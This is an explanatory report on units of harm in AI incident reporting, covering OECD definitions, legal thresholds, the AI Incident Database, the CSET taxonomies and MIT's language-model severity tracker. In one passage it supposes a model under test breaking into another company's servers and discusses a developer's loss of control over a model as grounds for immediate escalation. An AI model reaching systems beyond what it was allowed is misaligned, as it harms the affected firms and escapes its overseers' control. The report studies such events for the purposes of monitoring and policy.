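# Units of harm in AI incident reporting and what each leaves out

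## What AI incident reports count, and why the unit matters

AI incident reporting is the practice of recording events in which an AI system causes harm, or nearly does, so that others can learn from them or hold someone responsible. Aviation, nuclear power and healthcare have had such reporting systems for decades, but the practice is new for AI. Public databases collect news stories, developers keep their own records, and a few governments now require companies to report the worst cases. All of them have to decide how to measure harm. Some count incidents, some count deaths, dollars or people affected, and some rate each event on a scale from negligible to catastrophic. The choice of unit can change which harms get priority. A fraud that empties one company's account may rank above an error that takes a little money from thousands of people if harm is measured in dollars, but below it if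 harm is measured in people affected.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

In July 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) still found no consensus on what an AI "incident" is. The nearest thing to a common vocabulary comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its definitions, set out in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), depend first on whether harm has happened.

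If it has, the event is an AI incident. The full definition covers any "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to the health of a person or group
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
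- harm to property, communities or the environment

The health category includes psychological harm. The property category includes a company's financial loss and damage to its reputation, but damage to a private person's reputation belongs under rights. "Use" includes deliberate misuse, so a fraud committed with a cloned voice is an incident even if the software worked as its makers intended.

An AI incident counts as serious only if it causes a person's death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. Death is the only one of these criteria that doesn't require a judgment about seriousness. Perset and Aranda leave the meaning of "serious" to each jurisdiction because, they argue, it depends heavily on context. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts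 the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. "Disaster" is therefore a relative term, since a loss that overwhelms a small town may be manageable for a large city.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not done so, and a serious hazard is one that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. The OECD counts near misses, events that almost caused harm, as hazards. Wei and Heim treat them as incidents, as does the AI Incident Database, one of the most prominent public collections, under certain conditions. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires that something outside the system prevented the harm. An event therefore qualifies if a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects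 its own abnormal movement and shuts down. A voice-cloning scam also counts as a near harm, and therefore as an incident, if a bank employee stops the customer from paying.

The boundary between incidents and hazards is hard to keep even inside the OECD. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a website on which language models sort news stories, lists a case of December 2026 from Miaoli in Taiwan. A romance scammer used AI-generated pictures to ask an 81-year-old man for money, and bank staff and police stepped in before he lost any. This looks like a hazard by the 2024 definitions, but the website labels it an "incident". Foiled scams are common, so nobody can compare the totals of two databases without knowing how each classifies them.

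### Who counts harm, and what for

Public databases count incidents mostly to learn and to inform. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* states that the monitor's purpose is to provide evidence for policy discussions. By early December 2026, the monitor held about 19,660 incidents and hazards, each a cluster of news articles about the same event. The count depends on what the press covers, and the OECD acknowledges that it probably captures only a subset of what occurs. It is therefore better suited to questions about news coverage. For example, the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) uses it to track how the share of coverage shifts among 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks.

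Companies use measures of harm in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out how dangerous a model may become before they add safeguards or hold it back. They also exchange warnings for collective learning and prevention. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes this exchange from incident reporting, which it uses to mean formal notification to a government authority. The distinction matters because developers hold most of the early evidence, and outsiders who could assess the eventual harm cannot see the event that set it off. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that for most types of incident, almost nobody but the developer can see the hazard stage, and that developers have the least institutional incentive to report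 it.

Regulators count incidents to decide when a legal duty begins and whom to investigate. In Wei and Heim's survey, China and the European Union were the only jurisdictions that had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025; California followed that September. Wei and Heim also studied nine safety-critical industries in the United States and concluded that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to call for opposite designs. People who expect a fine have a reason not to report incidents. A unit that suits one purpose may therefore suit the other poorly. Learning benefits from a low reporting threshold and many small reports, whereas penalties require a threshold that companies can identify in advance and courts can apply afterwards.

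### Four choices behind a count

People arguing over whether a reporting rule is too weak often confuse four separate choices: which kind of harm to count, what unit to count it in, where to set the threshold, and whether assessors consider events singly or together.

The kind of harm determines what damage counts, and the unit is used to measure how much of it occurred. Harm to health, for example, can be measured in deaths, injuries or the number of people affected. Dollars can measure several kinds of harm, including wrecked cars, stolen money and the cost of repairing a server. Some kinds of harm have no obvious unit. Perset and Aranda give financial loss and the number of people affected as examples of quantifiable harm, and reputational harm as an example that is harder to quantify. A law may therefore recognise a kind of harm without providing a way to tell a large case from a small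 one.

The threshold is the amount of harm at which a duty to report or act begins. California's frontier AI law sets it at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, while a single death is enough under the EU AI Act. The AI Incident Database has a far lower threshold for inclusion, and a court filing that someone later corrected may qualify. Gomez and colleagues prefer a threshold in between and point to DORA, the EU's law on digital failures at financial firms. DORA uses several units, with thresholds of more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours in duration, two or more member states affected, and more than €100,000 in costs. An outage that costs little can therefore still count because of how long it lasts or how widely it spreads.

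Whether events are assessed singly or together can determine whether they meet a framework's threshold. Gomez and colleagues built a framework of eight criteria for deciding which incidents need international attention and applied it to ten documented cases. In one, thousands of people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. A single image might score 2 or 3 on a five-level severity scale, but the researchers scored the whole pattern at 4 or 5. The case reached their threshold only because one criterion lets assessors pool events that share a root cause. DORA requires such pooling, but the researchers find that existing AI frameworks assess incidents one by one.

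Pooling events did not remove the difficulty, because the scale still lacked a unit of harm. Gomez and colleagues also report that the Grok case reached only level 3 in every category when judged against the written descriptions of the levels. Its main harms, distress and loss of dignity, matched none of the descriptions, and the scale has no rule for adding a 3 in one category to a 3 in another. Their higher score for the case as a whole therefore rests more on judgement than on the scale's wording.

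Some harm is continuous, with no single incident marking its start or end. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for continuing low-level harm across large populations, such as the psychological effects of long conversations with chatbots. A rule that is triggered whenever harm is present would be triggered permanently in these cases. They suggest monitoring the rate of harm instead and escalating when it changes abnormally, as financial firms do with fraud losses.

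### One example, four rankings

Four invented incidents show why the unit matters. In incident A, an automated car crashes, killing 2 people and doing $200,000 of damage. In B, criminals clone an executive's voice and defraud one firm of $25 million. B has real precedents, including a $25.6 million scam that Wei and Heim mention. In C, an error in a scoring system stops benefit payments to 40,000 people, who lose $300 each, or $12 million in all. In D, a model under test enters another company's servers. Nobody is hurt, and the clean-up costs $50,000.

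Ranking the events by deaths, dollars lost or people affected gives three different orders. A fourth comes from a five-level scale published by MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Level 2 covers losses of $10,000 to $1 million, and level 3 covers losses of $1 million to $100 million or 1 to 99 deaths. An event that does several kinds of harm gets the highest level that applies, so A's two deaths determine its level, not its property damage. The table counts a defrauded or hacked firm as one affected party and doesn't count the families of the dead.

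| Invented incident | Deaths | Dollars | People or firms affected | Five-level scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Car crash | 2 (first) | $200,000 (third) | 2 (second) | Level 3 (joint first) |
| B. Voice-cloning fraud | 0 (joint second) | $25 million (first) | 1 (joint third) | Level 3 (joint first) |
| C. Benefits error | 0 (joint second) | $12 million (second) | 40,000 (first) | Level 3 (joint first) |
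| D. Server intrusion | 0 (joint second) | $50,000 (fourth) | 1 (joint third) | Level 2 (fourth) |

An office that could staff only one investigation would investigate the crash if it counted deaths, the fraud if it counted dollars, and the benefits case if it counted people affected. It could not use the scale to choose among the three.

The scale gives two deaths and a $25 million fraud the same level, but each level is meant to rank harms only within its own category, deaths against deaths and losses against losses. Mylius (2025), whose work underlies the scale, writes in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*: "We do not assert equivalence between harm levels across categories". That is a fair answer as long as readers keep the categories apart, but anyone who sorts incidents by their highest level in any category is treating the levels as equivalent. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that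 their own framework also makes unlike harms comparable, and say that it favours harms that are easy to quantify.

C's place in the table depends on whether the losses are assessed separately or together. A loss of $300 is level 1, the lowest on the scale, so 40,000 claimants who complained separately would produce 40,000 negligible incidents. Added together, the same losses make level 3. None of the four rankings reflects who bears the loss. For a household that lives on benefits, $300 may be the week's food. Gomez and colleagues propose adjusting severity for the vulnerability of the people affected, which existing scales do not do.

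D ranks last on all four measures, tied with B and C on deaths and with B on people affected. Yet a safety engineer might want to read about D first, since a model that got into a stranger's servers once could do so again with worse results. All four columns record only harm already done. In the OECD's terms, D is an incident because of the clean-up bill and arguably also a serious hazard, but the $50,000 figure doesn't reflect the hazard.

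One remedy is to stop measuring harm for certain events. Under Gomez and colleagues' framework, a developer's loss of control over a model triggers immediate escalation whatever the damage. Of the four incidents, probably only D would qualify. Gomez and colleagues take the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. They would reserve immediate escalation for cases where the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its effects. The drawback is that the list of such events must be written in advance, and a new kind of danger that is not on it would still be measured by its damage and recorded as a $50,000 incident.

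### What the OECD's reporting framework records

A year after the definitions, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) set out what a report should contain. It selected 29 criteria from 88 candidates in four existing schemes, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's portal for product recalls. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, supporting material, information about the submitter, the AI system's relation to the incident, the severity and the type of harm.

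Reporters rate severity using the OECD's terms, which run from hazard through serious hazard, incident and serious incident to disaster. They also choose one or more types of harm from physical, psychological, reputational, economic or property, environmental, public interest or critical infrastructure, and human or fundamental rights. Both lists include "other". A separate, optional field takes figures for economic losses, deaths, injuries, people affected and compensation.

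A valid report on the benefits error could therefore contain only "serious incident", "economic" and a few lines of description, with no mention of the 40,000 people. A report on the voice-cloning fraud could carry the same two labels. This is defensible because anyone can use the framework, and a victim or a journalist may not know the totals. Perset and colleagues argue that a short mandatory list streamlines reporting, and they let national authorities make more fields compulsory. But a collection with only the mandatory fields will make it harder to sort incidents by amount of harm than by kind. Its severity labels will also vary by country, because each jurisdiction decides what "serious" means.

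The framework is being developed into an international standard. In a May 2026 workshop presentation, *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, Garris described a working draft with 36 data elements and a target date of October 2027. Unlike the OECD's 2024 definitions, the draft counts near misses as incidents. It leaves legislators and the bodies that keep the counts to decide who must report an incident, to whom, and how much harm makes reporting mandatory.

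## The AI Incident Database: counting incidents and labelling harm

Editors of the AI Incident Database count events, and each event adds one to the total, whatever its size. Sean McGregor began the project in 2018, inspired by how the aviation industry collects and studies its failures. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) calls the database "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world". Whether it can measure harm depends on the rules for counting and on the severity labels that outside researchers have added.

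### How a news story becomes a numbered incident

Anyone can submit a news story, court filing or other public document. An editor stores the document as a report and searches for earlier records of the same event. If the event already has a record, the editor attaches the report to it; otherwise, the editor writes a short summary and opens a new incident with its own number. Atherton and McGregor require five things of a new incident: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or near harm, and at least one source that supports the account. The system has a causal role if the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it, even if the system was not the main cause.

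Under these rules, the total is a count of events, not a measure of harm. Editors attach later reports of more victims or larger losses to the existing incident, so a death toll could grow from one to a hundred without changing the total. An event's size alone does not qualify it as an incident. Even if thousands of people report a chatbot outage, editors record it only if it had a documented consequence, such as interrupted emergency care.

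The AI Incident Database counts events of very different sizes as one incident each. In two neighbouring entries from November 2026, Incident 1824 is a Taiwanese romance-scam ring that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least NT$900 million (about $28 million). Incident 1825 is a self-driving bus that hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, without injuring anyone. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists an even larger incident, a failure of Google's earthquake alerts for Android phones that reportedly left millions of people in Turkey without an urgent warning in 2023.

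Editors also have to decide where one event stops and the next begins. Atherton and McGregor allow a coordinated campaign to be a single incident, but usually prefer separate incidents if the victims, dates or countries are distinct and well documented. Sometimes they allow both, with one incident for the campaign and another for a notable episode within it. AI-generated airport videos of Kosovo's emigrants supporting the politician Albin Kurti are Incident 1515, and videos of emigrants opposing him are Incident 1516. The 20,000 victims in Taiwan, however, are covered by a single incident. Hoffmann (2025) points out in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that the database therefore covers more harmful events than it has incidents.

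By mid-November 2026, incident numbers in the database had reached 1828. The number of incidents may be slightly lower, because editors retire a number when two records describe the same event. No standard field records the amount of harm. Editors name the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the system, but any deaths or losses appear only in the title or in a description of about 500 characters.

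### Why a rising count does not show rising harm

Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 figure had passed the 2024 total by October. Editors are also adding entries faster. An earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) listed 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025. The figure for May to July 2026 was 148, and editors added about 210 more in the following three and a half months.

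Hoffmann takes the surge as a sign that current efforts to prevent harm may be falling short. The figures are consistent with that, but they would also rise if AI systems had become safer and people used them far more. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a denominator, such as miles driven for automated cars, which the database lacks. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as safety rates without one.

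The count also depends on where editors look. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around the country's election, then searched older local news for cases that the foreign press had missed. That search raised Kosovo's total, and Atherton cautions readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

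Work of this kind also changes the figures for past years. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021 and the earthquake alerts of 2023. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which charts the database's yearly totals, carries a warning that the figures for earlier years keep changing. The error can therefore also go in the other direction, with the total for a recent year too low because editors have not yet added all its incidents.

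The AI Incident Database's rules have changed too. By late 2022 its review queue had filled with reports of risks that had not yet led to any event. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) gave these their own category, "issues", which roughly correspond to the OECD's hazards. The database's editors expect the rules to keep growing. That is sensible for a new technology, but it means that counts from 2020 and 2026 don't use quite the same criteria.

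A developer searching for precedents can ignore most of these problems, because one well-documented failure is enough to learn from. They matter to anyone who wants to measure how total harm changes over time. Even if the database covered every incident, a year with 300 fake celebrity endorsements would have a higher incident count than a year with 200 fatal crashes.

### CSET's first taxonomy: one tier for deaths, money and liberties

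Researchers who wanted to know how bad the incidents were had to add that information themselves. In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, created a taxonomy, a fixed set of questions to answer about each incident, and applied it to 100 of them. Two annotators classified each incident independently. The definitions and results are on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page. Its broadest measure is an overall severity tier:

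| Tier | Harm to people | Harm to other interests | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None specified | Minor inconvenience or expense, easily remedied | 46 |
| Minor | None specified | Limited damage to property, social stability, the political system or civil liberties | 19 |
| Moderate | Injuries but no deaths | Material effect on financial, property, social or political interests, or on civil liberties | 12 |
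| Severe | A small number killed or gravely injured | Significant disruption of the same interests or liberties across at least a region or country | 6 |
| Critical | Many killed | Serious disruption of financial, property, social or political interests, nationally or globally | Not shown |
| Unclear | | | 16 |

The ratings add up to 99 incidents. The page shows at most five values for each field, so the missing incident may have been rated critical.

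Every tier above negligible also covers harm that nearly happened, so a car that narrowly misses a pedestrian can get the same severity rating as one that kills someone. This is useful to an engineer, who would want to fix both cars, but the tier doesn't measure harm done. A separate field records whether harm occurred. The annotators recorded harm in 41 incidents and a near miss in 15, and could not tell in the other 44.

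Putting different kinds of harm in one tier also sets how much of one counts as equal to another. A single death is enough for the severe tier, but damage to civil liberties must extend across a region or country to reach it. One person's wrongful imprisonment would therefore be moderate at most, the same as an injury. The critical tier does not include civil liberties. None of the definitions include psychological harm, although the annotators found it in 18 incidents and physical harm in 17.

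Other fields record deaths and money separately, but crudely. The field for lives lost takes only yes or no, with 8 incidents marked yes and 92 marked no. Incident 3, which covers two Boeing 737 Max crashes that killed 346 people, and Incident 4, in which a self-driving Uber car killed one pedestrian, would both be marked yes. The field for financial cost takes a stated or estimated sum, if the sources report one.

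The fields are also somewhat inconsistent. Under the written definitions, any incident involving a death should be rated severe or critical, but eight incidents involved deaths and at most seven can have received either rating.

Of the 100 early incidents covered, 46 amounted to an inconvenience or expense that was easy to put right. A count alone would not show how minor these incidents were. Because the results cover only 100 early records, they cannot show that nearly half of all AI incidents are trivial.

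### The 2023 framework: harm that an outsider can verify

CSET's next taxonomy dropped the overall tier. It grew out of *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a general framework based on whether an outsider could verify the harm. Tangible harm is material, such as an injury, a death, a financial loss or damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. A third party can observe it, confirm it afterwards and usually quantify it.

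Intangible harm includes discrimination, violations of rights or privacy, and psychological harm. Its causes and effects may be visible, but the harm itself generally is not. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a child who sees a violent video. An onlooker might notice tears, but the child could be harmed without crying, and nobody could verify the harm later as they could a broken arm.

The framework also distinguishes a "harm event", in which harm occurred, from a "harm issue", in which harm reasonably could have occurred. Suppose a self-driving car runs a red light. If it injures a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, that is a near miss, which the framework treats as an especially imminent kind of issue. If the junction is empty, that is an ordinary issue, because the same fault could still hurt someone later.

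Hoffmann and Frase argue that data on tangible harm is more consistent, less noisy and easier to analyse, and that separating it out lets organisations with different values share what they agree on. They base this on about a year of annotating incidents. Annotators identified death most consistently and disagreed more often about intangible harm. For example, an AI-controlled camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people might say the fans were disappointed, while others might see emotional distress and therefore harm.

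This argument concerns reliability rather than importance, but it still affected what CSET recorded. The version for the AI Incident Database covers only three intangible harms: detrimental content such as misinformation, unequal treatment based on a protected characteristic, and violations of rights or democratic norms. Hoffmann and Frase chose these three partly because they were frequent and relatively easy to assess, and left psychological harm and privacy for possible later editions. Distress that led to medical bills could still enter the data, but as a financial loss.

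The fields on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page record the number of deaths and injuries, which is an improvement on the old yes-or-no answer. But under the instructions, a lost limb and a scraped elbow each count as one injury. There is no field for the size of a financial loss or the number of people affected. The invented voice-cloning fraud and benefits error from the previous section would therefore look much the same, as tangible harm with no deaths or injuries.

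Hoffmann and Frase planned to add severity (how badly an incident affects people) and spread (how far its effects reach). They wrote that research into measuring both was continuing, particularly for intangible harm. The published taxonomy has no field for either. CSET annotated more than 200 incidents, and Hoffmann's 2025 study of the data examined how harm comes about. In a random sample of 200 incidents, 89 involved an AI system that failed, but the study did not rate the severity of the results. Others have since taken up severity, and language models now classify the same incidents for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026).

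### What the editors could not settle

By 2024 the database held more than 750 incidents. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), who had worked on the database and its taxonomies, reviewed which incidents had been hardest to record. They found that some uncertainty about the extent of harm is unavoidable. Public reports often omit how many people an incident harmed. Companies know more, but their logs may be incomplete or lost. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI. Mandatory reporting would therefore reduce the uncertainty but not eliminate it.

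Harm spread over many people is hard to divide into incidents. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Some families fell into debt, and many children went into foster care. The database lists this as one incident, though Paeth and colleagues could not say exactly when it began or ended, or whether each family's experience should count separately.

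In one case, YouTube's recommendations allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election result. Even if this damaged public debate, it is unclear whether it harmed any individual viewer. Paeth and colleagues consider society-wide harms like this among the most pressing to identify, and perhaps the hardest to compare with other incidents.

Better definitions and examples also reduced disagreement among annotators but did not eliminate it, partly because people brought different cultural and personal experience to the task. It was often hard to tell whether intangible harm had definitely occurred or only might have. Paeth and colleagues give no rate of disagreement, so it is hard to know how far to trust any single label. They point to a partial remedy in the database's separate taxonomy of the technical causes of failures, where annotators mark each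 entry as known or only potential and keep the text that supports it.

The October 2026 rules have since changed some of this. They include instructions for recording a campaign alongside its parts, and they let editors list privacy or environmental quality as the thing harmed. But the rules seem to have become stricter about society-wide harm. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues wrote that the database took a broad view and included such cases. Atherton and McGregor now tell editors to file a statistical disparity as an issue if the source identifies no particular events. A study showing that an algorithm disadvantages thousands of people may therefore add nothing to the incident count until someone documents actual decisions.

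### Does the press decide what counts?

The database draws on public sources, so it omits harms that nobody publicises. People who work with the data largely accept that this skews the results. According to Hoffmann and Frase, more than 99% of the reports were in English in March 2023. Hoffmann adds that the media favour events that grab attention or fit current debates.

Iradukunda (2026, *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*) found that African countries accounted for about 4.2% of the database's incidents between February 2020 and July 2026, although more than 1.5 billion people live there. Lower use of AI might explain part of this geographical gap. But most of the recorded cases were deepfakes, scams and similar harms, which are easy to find because they circulate in public. Iradukunda argues that diffuse harms and harms inside less visible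 institutions probably go unreported because so few people monitor them.

Harm from routine administration is easy to miss in rich countries as well. In Arkansas, an algorithm that set disabled people's hours of home care made errors affecting more than 19% of people in the programme. Hoffmann reports that neither the state agency nor the software's supplier noticed the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the algorithm. Without the lawsuit, an editor might have had nothing to find. Hoffmann also suspects that the database under-represents systems that work as designed but disrupt the place where they are used, such as scheduling software that gave Starbucks staff unpredictable hours.

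Hoffmann lists AI's energy consumption, over-reliance on AI in education, and the effect of AI companions on human relationships as harms that rarely appear as separate incidents. These harms are ongoing conditions, so they do not fit naturally in a database of events, and more or better journalism would not make them fit.

Companies could fill some of the gaps, since they see complaints and faults that outsiders do not. McGregor attributes their silence to legal risk, because a frank internal record of harm could become evidence in lawsuits against the company. Governments find it politically difficult to collect data that might increase the liabilities of powerful firms.

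Still, the filter is broader than press coverage. Atherton and McGregor prefer to base an incident on a primary document, such as a court filing or a regulator's notice. Of the five latest reports on the database's home page in mid-November 2026, only one came from a news organisation; the others came from a research institute, a medical association, a city government and a medical school. Five reports are a tiny sample, but they suggest that inclusion depends on whether anyone, journalist or not, publishes an account.

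The OECD's monitor depends on the press more directly, because software finds its incidents and hazards in news articles. The software also lets it add entries much faster. The monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards around 10 November 2026 and about 19,565 some three weeks later. That increase of about 630 equals about a third of everything in the AI Incident Database.

The difference is partly due to the projects including different kinds of events. In early December the OECD's list included a lawsuit by Icecat, a Dutch data company, over OpenAI's alleged use of its product database to train ChatGPT. The OECD's definition covers violations of intellectual property rights in the development of AI, but Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to record an event merely because someone collected data for training.

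The monitor's speed has not made its coverage more even. Iradukunda found that African incidents made up about 1.3% of the monitor's total, less than a third of their share in the AI Incident Database. Human editors can choose to search African fact-checking sites or spend weeks on Kosovo's local news, whereas the monitor's coverage reflects the balance of its news feed.

The monitor's volume allows one comparison that the smaller database does not. The OECD reports that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Because this share is measured against news coverage rather than AI use, it could fall because AI causes less harm or because journalists are writing more about investment and new products.

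## The MIT AI Incident Tracker: five severity levels for thirteen kinds of harm

The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds severity ratings, which the AI Incident Database lacks. A language model reads the database's reports on each incident and rates the harm in each of 13 categories from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Simon Mylius developed the tool in early 2025 as a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Arcola AI now runs the software for the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which is part of MIT FutureTech. According to the initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker covers 1,600 incidents, far more than CSET's annotators could classify by hand.

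### From news reports to ratings

The model rates each incident in two steps, which Mylius described in April 2025. It first receives all the database's reports on the incident, writes a summary, sorts the reported harms into categories and adds other labels, such as the type of risk. In a separate request, it then receives only the structured list of harms and rates the severity of each. Mylius withheld the original reports at this stage because their commentary contributed to wrong ratings.

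For the invented voice-cloning fraud, the model might first list a $25 million loss and the misuse of an executive's voice. In the second step, it would rate the loss at level 3 and leave most other categories at level 1. Separating the steps keeps an article's indignant tone from inflating a rating, but any harm the model misses in the first step goes unrated in the second. The model also writes a short justification for each decision, so a user can trace a doubtful rating to its source.

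The full data are more detailed than the tracker's charts. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed an export of 10 June 2026 with 1,498 incidents and the ten categories then in use. Each incident has 30 severity ratings, three per category: one for direct harm, one for secondary harm and one for harm that the model infers from the incident information.

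### How accurate the ratings are

In April 2025, Mylius's spot-checks suggested that the model's rating differed from a human reader's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. The scale then ran from 0 to 10, so a one-point error mattered less than it would today. Some ratings differed by much more, in some cases because the reports lacked detail or were inconsistent. Errors were more common in categories that depend on wording than in those that depend on numbers. *Incident Tracker* (2025), an update note from that June, introduced the five-level scale, with tighter definitions meant to make grading more consistent. Mylius then reclassified the whole database.

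In June 2026 MIT published a comparison of language models' severity ratings with those of human experts. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents in the original ten categories, using the same reports and instructions as the model. MIT measured their agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, and which penalises a gap of three levels much more heavily than a gap of one. Their agreement was only 0.31, conventionally called "fair". The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on consensus ratings, with which MIT compared the ratings of eight language models. Several models matched the consensus at least as closely as the reviewers had initially matched each other.

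The models therefore agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, though agreement was fairly low in both cases. The comparison slightly favours the models, because they were compared with a consensus reached after discussion, which is more stable than one reviewer's first opinion. However, kappa can be low even when two people agree on most ratings, if nearly all the ratings are the same. That may have happened here, since a typical incident does no harm in most categories. Ten incidents are too few to settle the question, and MIT plans a larger study.

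Narrower questions seem to produce better agreement. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) used a language model to check incidents against specific questions, such as one about injuries involving automated vehicles, and to extract the quantity of harm. On the vehicle question, average agreement was 0.69 between the model and the human raters, and 0.56 among the humans. These figures aren't directly comparable with MIT's, because the study used a different form of kappa and only a few raters, but they are consistent with Mylius's observation that numbers are easier to rate than descriptions.

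### What the five levels cover

The fullest published wording of the scale comes from MIT FutureTech, which gave it to experts forecasting harm from AI. The table shortens the definitions for four of the ten original categories.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data | None, or minor violations |
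| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression, weakened democratic institutions |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Data on more than 1 million people, up to a society-wide collapse of privacy | Breakdown of democratic institutions, authoritarian takeover |
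| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy | Global collapse of democracy or permanent authoritarian rule |

The bands for deaths are wide. A car that kills one pedestrian and a factory accident that kills 99 workers are both level 3. Level 4 runs from 100 deaths to a million, so its upper limit is 10,000 times its lower one. In the data, the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people, have a 4 for direct physical harm, the same score that a disaster that killed 900,000 people would get.

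The death toll changes an incident's level at only three points: the first death, the hundredth, and the one that takes the total past a million. A faulty product that had killed two people could kill another 97 without changing level, and a regulator who watched only the level would miss those deaths.

Injuries alone may never rate above level 2. *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, Thompson's slides for the US standards agency NIST, defines level 3 as "loss of life (1–99 deaths)". By that definition, 10,000 severe injuries with no deaths would rank below a single death. The longer wording is less clear, because "casualties" can include the wounded.

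Early reports may give only rough figures, such as dozens of deaths or losses in the millions, which are enough to choose a wide band but not a narrow one. Harm also varies so much in size that a scale with equal steps would put almost every incident at the bottom. The change from a scale of 0 to 10 to one of 1 to 5 gave up detail in the hope of more consistent ratings. This is reasonable for a tool that sorts incidents, and the data include separate fields for the number of people involved. The five-level scale is less suitable for measuring whether a known problem is getting worse.

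The levels also cannot be meaningfully added or averaged. They rank incidents, but as Giudici and colleagues point out, a ranking alone does not justify treating the steps between levels as equal. If one incident caused a single death and another caused 500,000, their average level would be 3.5, which is almost useless for describing either.

In the June 2026 export, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents were at level 1 for direct financial loss and ten were at level 5, which starts at $100 billion. Ten losses that large are hard to believe, so the model probably counted falls in share prices or misread some of the reports.

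The published versions of the scale also differ. In MIT FutureTech's wording, level 4 ends at $10 billion and level 5 begins at $100 billion for both financial loss and property damage, so a $50 billion loss has no level. Thompson's version closes this gap for financial loss by extending level 4 to $100 billion. It also assigns ambiguous cases to the lower level. The gap looks like a mistake, and few real incidents will fall into it. It matters more for forecasts, because an expert who expected a $50 billion cyberattack had to guess which level to choose.

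### Three new categories and one nearly empty one

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* now lists three categories that were not in the June 2026 export: psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Epistemic harm broadly means damage to people's ability to find out what is true. The initiative says it added the three for the tracker but gives no reason.

The likely reason is that the original ten categories had no good place for these harms. Those ten came from CSET's framework, which let users define their own categories. If a chatbot drove someone to a breakdown without physical injury, the old scale might have put the incident at level 1 in every category. False medical advice fitted poorly under democratic norms. A sexual image of a child would probably have come under toxic or malicious content, where level 2 ranges from highly offensive material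 to misinformation that harms thousands.

The new categories make such harms easier to find, but they affect comparisons over time. The tracker takes an incident's overall severity from its highest rating in any category, so an extra category can raise the overall rating but never lower it. Comparing old and new results requires rating both periods on the same 13 categories. MIT's comparison with human experts covered only the first ten categories, so it provides no evidence about how well the model rates the other three.

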